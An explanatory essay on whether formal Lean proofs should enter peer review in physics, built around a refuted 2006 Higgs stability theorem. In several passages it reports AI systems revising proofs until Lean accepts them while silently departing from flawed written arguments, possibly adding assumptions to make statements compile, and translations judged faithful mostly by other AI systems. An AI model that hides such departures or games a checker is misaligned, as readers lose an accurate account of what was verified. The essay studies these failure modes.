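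OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. He has no reason to think that the papers would fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet run all four. The 38 cases therefore provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's theorems are true, but they do show that a paper can come with Lean code without having a formally proved main theorem.

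### How often do statements go wrong?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI translations of mathematical statements into Lean compile without being faithful. A translation counted as faithful if it compiled and two language models from different families agreed that it matched the original. For an AI agent that could use Lean while it worked, the share of translations that compiled was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share counted as faithful. People reviewed every translation that the models had rejected and confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 of those points. Lean's error messages helped the agent produce more code that compiled, but nearly half of the gain consisted of statements that failed the faithfulness test.

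A dispute over textbooks shows how much the two measures can differ. Hales lists as one of the milestones of 2026 a project by researchers at Meta that translated much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean users were less impressed. Jack McCarthy, one of those users, examined a book in which 56% of the target statements were done, according to the Meta paper. He could not find a statement without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. The researchers had checked that the translations were faithful, but mostly with other AI systems.

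*EconCSLib* (2026), a project that formalizes research in economics and computation, collects each paper's definitions and theorem statements in one short file without proofs. A person only has to compare that file with the paper, and Lean checks the proofs, which can run to over a hundred thousand lines. This approach seems sensible for physics too, as long as the file includes all the definitions that the statements depend on.

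### When the written proof is wrong

Suppose the kernel is sound and the formal theorem is exactly the one in the paper. The proof in the paper can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a "proof" that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong. At x = 0, for instance, the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which is clearly non-negative for x ≥ −1. ChatGPT used the correct version, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the proof had "compiled in Lean" might think that Lean had confirmed the faulty argument.

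This happens because the AI system keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it. If a step in the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from that step. *FaithSieve* (2026), which tries to use Lean to grade written proofs step by step, also warns that a strong prover may prove the final claim directly and skip over a mistake in the written proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI had published a written proof and a Lean proof that a solution can blow up in finite time under a smooth outside force. One lemma in the written proof concerns the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known periodic function of two variables and N takes a derivative in a fixed direction. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of φ using m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean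 theorem requires m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof sums a Fourier series, which expresses F as a sum of waves with frequencies k. Solving for φ requires dividing each wave's coefficient by a number that can be small, which can slow the coefficients' decay by one power of |k|. With m + 4 derivatives of F, the terms of the series shrink like 1/|k|³, which is fast enough for the sum to converge in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so its terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴.

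The Lean proof also differs from the written proof in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, where it reaches a different bound by a different method. The written proof cites a known theorem about certain integral operators. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operators, which introduces an extra term containing the gradient of the velocity.

The mismatch between the prose and the Lean code does not cast doubt on the Navier–Stokes theorem, which has been formally proved. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's written proof contains a mistake. The written argument for m + 4 derivatives looks fine, and F has derivatives of every order, so requiring one more does not affect the theorem. The mismatch matters to a reader who wants to reuse the sharper bound elsewhere, because Lean has not checked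 that bound.

The three researchers also argue more generally that no AI system can translate all mathematical texts faithfully. A textbook might define n as the smallest natural number for which some polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, then set r = 1/(n + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if there is such an n. For the equation x + y = n there is none, because x = n and y = 0 always solve it. Lean's usual function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation would set r = 1 and still compile. The same convention of returning default values could have hidden the ill-defined covariance in the quantum field theory project.

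No algorithm can decide for every such polynomial whether n exists, and Bastounis and colleagues prove that the problem is even harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. But their proof is about all possible texts. A translator can often tell that the objects in a particular paper exist, just as programmers often know that a particular program stops. In practice, somebody has to compare the written proof with the formal one before Lean's check can count as evidence for the written proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not avoid this, since someone must then compare two English proofs.

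### The Higgs result

Tooby-Smith's counterexample does well on all three counts, and the kernel is the smallest concern. His March proofs probably ran on a version of Lean that still had the July bug. But triggering that bug takes a metaprogram that sends a malformed definition directly to the kernel, which nobody would do by accident while proving inequalities about Higgs fields. More importantly, the counterexample does not depend on Lean, because anyone can check it on paper in a few lines.

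Refuting a formal statement refutes the original theorem only if the translation is accurate. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false in Lean, but that is not evidence against the original theorem. If Tooby-Smith had mistranslated condition C, he might have refuted a theorem that nobody had claimed. He wrote the definitions by hand, which does not rule out such a mistake.

The counterexample is conclusive because the 2006 recipe also fails on it when someone works through it by hand. Maniatis and colleagues, who knew best what their theorem meant, accepted the finding. The bound they added matches Tooby-Smith's criterion, so his formal definition of stability agrees with theirs.

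The counterexample had no earlier written proof, so it hardly matters whether its formal proof follows one. But following the written proof did matter for finding the error. Tooby-Smith was trying to reproduce the 2006 argument step by step, and he noticed the gap because he could not fill it. If the theorem had been true and only its one-sentence proof inadequate, an AI system told to prove the theorem in Lean could have found a better proof without mentioning the gap, as ChatGPT did with the polynomial.

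## Should formal proof become part of peer review in physics?

The 2006 theorem passed peer review and became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith calls its failure "a strong motive for making formal verification the gold standard for physics papers", but he does not say what journals should do about it. Editors could require a formal proof, or treat one as a mark of reliability that most papers will lack. A requirement would shut out most of physics today, because Lean's libraries do not cover enough of the background. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed a policy like the second for decades.

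The physicists closest to the case have responded more to the theorem than to the proposal to make formal proof part of peer review. Maniatis and colleagues corrected their paper, but with conventional proofs. Igor Ivanov discussed with Tooby-Smith why checking a potential along rays can mislead. Sven Krippendorf, who also discussed the paper with Tooby-Smith, later co-wrote a review of formalized physics that cites the Higgs error, but Tooby-Smith was also a co-author. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture on mathematical discovery with AI, recommends PhysLean to theoretical physicists, a much less demanding step than making formal proof a gold standard.

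### Letting referees judge interest and novelty

In 1967, the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn created Automath, an ancestor of today's proof assistants (Hariharan, 2026, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*). In 1991, he wrote that referees who receive a computer-checked proof "need not bother about correctness" and can ask whether the paper is interesting and new.

Bernstein (2025) gives the fullest recent version of this argument in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*. He wants mathematicians to publish a computer-checked proof together with the ordinary one. Usually, if a proof is checked by computer at all, someone else does it years later. Authors already understand their proof, so they need less time to formalize it than a stranger would. If the proof is wrong, they find out before anyone builds on it. They can also write the formal proof first and extract the readable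 one from it.

Alan Bundy argued in 2011 that authors who formalize their proofs would get quicker refereeing and would not have to fear an embarrassing error. Referees often delay papers because checking proofs is slow, or because they want to look as if they are checking them.

There is some evidence that formalization can keep up with peer review. In 2021 Thomas Bloom proved that any sufficiently dense set of whole numbers contains finitely many whose reciprocals add up to 1. He and Bhavik Mehta formalized the proof in Lean before Bloom received a referee's report. But Bernstein points out that the Lean proof may still have come too late to save the referee any work.

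In the Higgs case, formal proof would have helped the authors more than the referee. If they had formalized the 2006 argument before publishing, they would have got stuck at the missing bound before anyone cited the paper. It would be unfair to blame them for not trying. Isabelle and Coq existed in 2006, but Lean and Mathlib did not, and Tooby-Smith says the authors used the best methods of their time.

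### Hours and money

Bernstein quotes two older estimates for formalization by hand. In 2008 Thomas Hales gave the standard benchmark as one week for a page of textbook mathematics, or $150 a page at an outsourced wage. In 2014 Jeremy Avigad and John Harrison wrote that an expert in ideal conditions could formalize half a page to a page in a long day. Formalizing the 19-page Higgs paper from 2006 would take 19 weeks or cost $2,850 by Hales's figures, and would take 19 to 38 working days by Avigad and Harrison's. These are only rough guides, since much of the paper is not proof. Tooby-Smith formalized part of it and does not report his hours.

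Bernstein's own experience was more encouraging. He wrote formal proofs for four of his papers, starting as a beginner, and needed a few weeks for each. The rest of the work on those papers took about a year in total, and he considers the extra time noticeable but manageable. For two other papers, the libraries lacked the necessary background, and he estimated that adding it would take a few months per paper. Most physicists would currently face this longer task. He also warns against extrapolating too far from a few case studies.

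AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to write proofs in Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes himself as probably the worst student in the Lean course he took in autumn 2025. In early 2026, he and Jaume de Dios Pont used language models to formalize two of their joint papers within a month, and more than a dozen colleagues have since formalized papers of their own. The process was difficult at first and the code was very poor, but both have improved considerably since February.

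In November 2026, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor published *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, which includes prompts for formalizing any paper under 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib and its own contents. They expect parts of their advice to go out of date within months. The stability argument in the Higgs paper would probably meet those conditions, since it needs only linear algebra, inequalities and some calculus. A calculation in quantum field theory often would not, because Mathlib lacks much of what it builds on.

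| Method | Material | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, Bernstein | Four new papers with theorems | A few weeks per paper |
| By hand, Bernstein's estimate | Two papers whose background is missing from the libraries | A few months per paper |
| With AI, Taylor | Two mathematics papers | Within one month for both, after about 10 hours of classes |
| With AI, FormalScience | 200 university physics problems | One physicist for a month, and about $50 |

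More than a quarter of the formal statements in the bottom row had lost some of the original logic, so that row is less of a bargain than it looks. Taylor's users also need a subscription to a frontier AI model, and the table leaves out the time a referee would spend reading the result.

Credit is a separate obstacle. Bernstein notes that some mathematicians see formalizing a published proof as rote work. The people who do it then tend to stress the gaps they fixed, and the original authors reply that these were minor. Putting a proof and its formalization in one paper avoids this quarrel, because the author gets credit for both. This only works for new papers. Someone else has to formalize old ones such as the Higgs paper, and Tooby-Smith got a paper out of doing so because the theorem was false.

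### Physics without theorems

Many physics papers report measurements, simulations or estimates and contain no theorems. Scientific American's *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake* describes an alleged bug in the code behind one such paper. Sawala, who wrote a rebuttal, said that a reviewer is usually an expert in only some parts of a paper. The Harvard cosmologist Daniel Eisenstein doubted that a reviewer could reasonably have been expected to catch the bug. A formal proof of the paper's equations would not have caught it either, unless someone had also proved that the program implemented them.

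Tooby-Smith's proposal can avoid this objection if it applies only to the parts of a paper with well-defined mathematics, a limit he already accepts for what can go into Physlib. "Gold standard for physics papers" would then be too broad, and "gold standard for theorems in physics papers" would be more accurate. That narrower standard would cover a small part of the literature, including the 2006 paper.

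A related objection is that physics has done well with loose proofs. The best-known debate about this began in 1993, when the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn wrote about speculative mathematics, much of it inspired by physics. They compared the role of proof in mathematics to that of experiment in physics. They accepted speculation but wanted authors to label unproved claims clearly and leave a large share of the credit for whoever proved them. Michael Atiyah replied that new ideas need freedom in their early, dubious stages. William Thurston replied that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, and that its reliability comes mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, not from checking formal arguments.

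Both sides can find support in the Higgs case. The false clause did little harm to physics, as Atiyah might have expected. But experiment could never have exposed it. A collider can show whether nature has a second Higgs doublet, but only proof can test whether condition C guarantees stability for every potential. Jaffe and Quinn's remedy would have required very little change, since the paper could have called the marginal case a conjecture and kept everything else.

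Physicists also ignored rigour because mathematics was slow. In 4gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists*, a former theoretical physicist turned science journalist writes that physicists have often moved on by the time mathematicians establish a result. He thinks AI weakens this excuse because it has made mathematics fast. He also points out that many disputes about quantum gravity are about what a theory implies, which a proof might settle if the theory had clear axioms.

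### What would still be left for the referee

De Bruijn's promise that referees "need not bother about correctness" goes a little too far, because someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, also warns that formalizations can go wrong at this step.

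This remaining work is manageable for the Higgs counterexample. The definitions behind the final Lean statement take up fewer than a hundred lines, most of them lists of parameters and formulas. Liehr and colleagues say that learning to read Lean takes far less time than learning to write proofs in it. They practised with a game in which a language model translated a theorem twice, once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error. Journals could train referees in the same way. Taylor needed about 10 hours of classes before he could check with confidence that his papers were formalized correctly, though checking his own theorems is easier than checking a stranger's.

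The referee also has to judge the physics. OpenAI recently announced a result on the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the type of theory that describes the nuclear forces. It asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to organize a check before publication, and Jaffe joined his team. According to 4gravitons, the important question is whether the mathematics represents Yang–Mills theory, and answering it takes expertise in physics. The blogger half-jokingly suggests releasing the Lean version first so that everyone can work on understanding it.

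Some critics think formal checks miss the point of reviewing. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, repeat an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979. In their view, people come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it, generalizing it and absorbing it into their own work. A mass of machine-made proofs that nobody understands uses up the limited attention this process depends on. Hales, by contrast, values mathematics above all for its reliability in support of science and civilization.

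The 2006 theorem is an awkward example for DeMillo and Lipton. Physicists read it, cited it and generalized it to more doublets without noticing the error, which spread with the generalization. But DeMillo and Lipton could fairly answer that Tooby-Smith found the error by working through the argument himself, and that a Lean certificate alone would have taught physicists much less than his explanation did.

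Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, raises a more personal objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority and would not say he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. Readers who trust an anonymous referee don't meet that standard either, but a Lean proof at least lets them repeat the check.

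### What journals and preprint servers ask for

The clearest requirements come from specialist journals. *Annals of Formalized Mathematics* published its first issue in July 2025, and its founders hoped that a dedicated journal would help define the field, according to CNRS. Under its *Instructions for authors*, a manuscript should come with open-source code that referees can inspect. *Formalized Mathematics*, a journal associated with the Mizar proof assistant, asks authors to state who formulated a proof and who formalized it if their contributions differ considerably. Bernstein also mentions POPL, a programming languages conference where many papers use the proof assistant Coq.

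Physics journals can evidently still publish a theorem without a machine-checked proof. The *European Physical Journal C* accepted the corrected version of the Higgs theorem in June 2026, although Lean had just helped to refute the earlier version and had not checked the new proofs.

The strongest recommendations are for AI companies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the Advisory Group on Mathematics and AI, which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks these companies to formalize the proofs they release "as far as possible". If formalizing a whole paper would take too long, the group asks them to state clearly how much of it they have formalized. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends only the traditional steps of a preprint, peer review and talks.

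The preprint server arXiv has focused on the number of submissions and on carelessness. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, which led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a stricter limit on how often people can submit, starting on 1 October. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors also risk a year's suspension if their papers contain unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist. These rules may keep out careless papers, but the 2006 paper was careful.

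This growth strengthens the case for formal proofs, because papers are becoming easy to write while refereeing still takes a lot of work. *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) would go further and do without journals. A physics journal could take the more modest step of borrowing the Advisory Group's idea and asking all authors which of their theorems have a formal proof. Answering "none" would take a few seconds, and referees would know where to spend their time.

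### Four ways to catch the Higgs error

Referees let the invalid theorem through in 2006, and formalization exposed it in 2026. The rest of this comparison, including whether a less laborious method would have worked as well, is inferred from the mathematics and has not been tested.

| Remedy | What it would have had to do | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful referee | Ask for one lower bound that holds in all directions | The marginal case, if a proof for strong and weak stability seemed sufficient |
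| Numerical search | Start with parameters exactly on the boundary and follow V downhill as the direction changes | The whole error, if it drew parameters at random or kept to fixed rays |
| Language model | Question the one-sentence proof and construct an unstable potential | The error, if it accepted the usual account in the literature |
| Formalization | Supply the bound before choosing a direction | Mistakes in definitions or in parts that nobody formalized |

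A referee could have found the error with pencil and paper by asking what happens to the lowest value of V along a direction as J4 approaches zero, which is a natural question. But the referee would have had to suspect a single sentence in a paper with many longer and more intimidating calculations. The two worked examples would also have been reassuring, since the theorem gives the right answer for both.

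The numerical search could fail even if someone had already guessed the parameters of Tooby-Smith's potential. For large K0, the lowest value of V at that field size is about −¾K0^(2/3), which is −75 at K0 = 1,000 and −7,500 at K0 = 1,000,000. A program that moves toward lower values of V could find this trend, but one that tries random directions probably would not, because at K0 = 1,000,000 fewer than one direction in 100 million gives a negative V.

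Even a clear downward trend would not prove that the potential is unstable, since a stable potential close to the boundary can also fall a long way before it turns upwards. Guessing the parameters is even harder, because the search would need to find a potential where J4 grows unusually slowly near the point where it vanishes.

A current language model could very probably find a counterexample if asked whether condition C is sufficient in the marginal case, but it is less clear whether the model would check this during a routine review. If its report included an explicit potential, an editor could easily verify the objection by inserting a few field values and seeing V fall. Without one, the editor would have to judge whether the objection was valid, as physicists had to do with Song's mistaken correction to Kannike. Testing a model on this paper today would require one trained before March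 2026, because a newer one might reproduce the answer from its training data.

Formalization can expose errors that nobody suspects. Tooby-Smith expected the theorem to be true, but the missing bound stopped him from proving it. His work would not have caught an error in the paper's search for the vacuum, which he did not formalize, and an AI system told to make the theorem compile might have added an assumption that removed the marginal case. But catching this error required only the definition of stability, the formula for the potential and an attempt to prove one "if and only if" statement, not a formal version of all 19 pages. A journal that asked for formal proofs only of such exact claims would have caught it with far less work than formalizing the whole paper.
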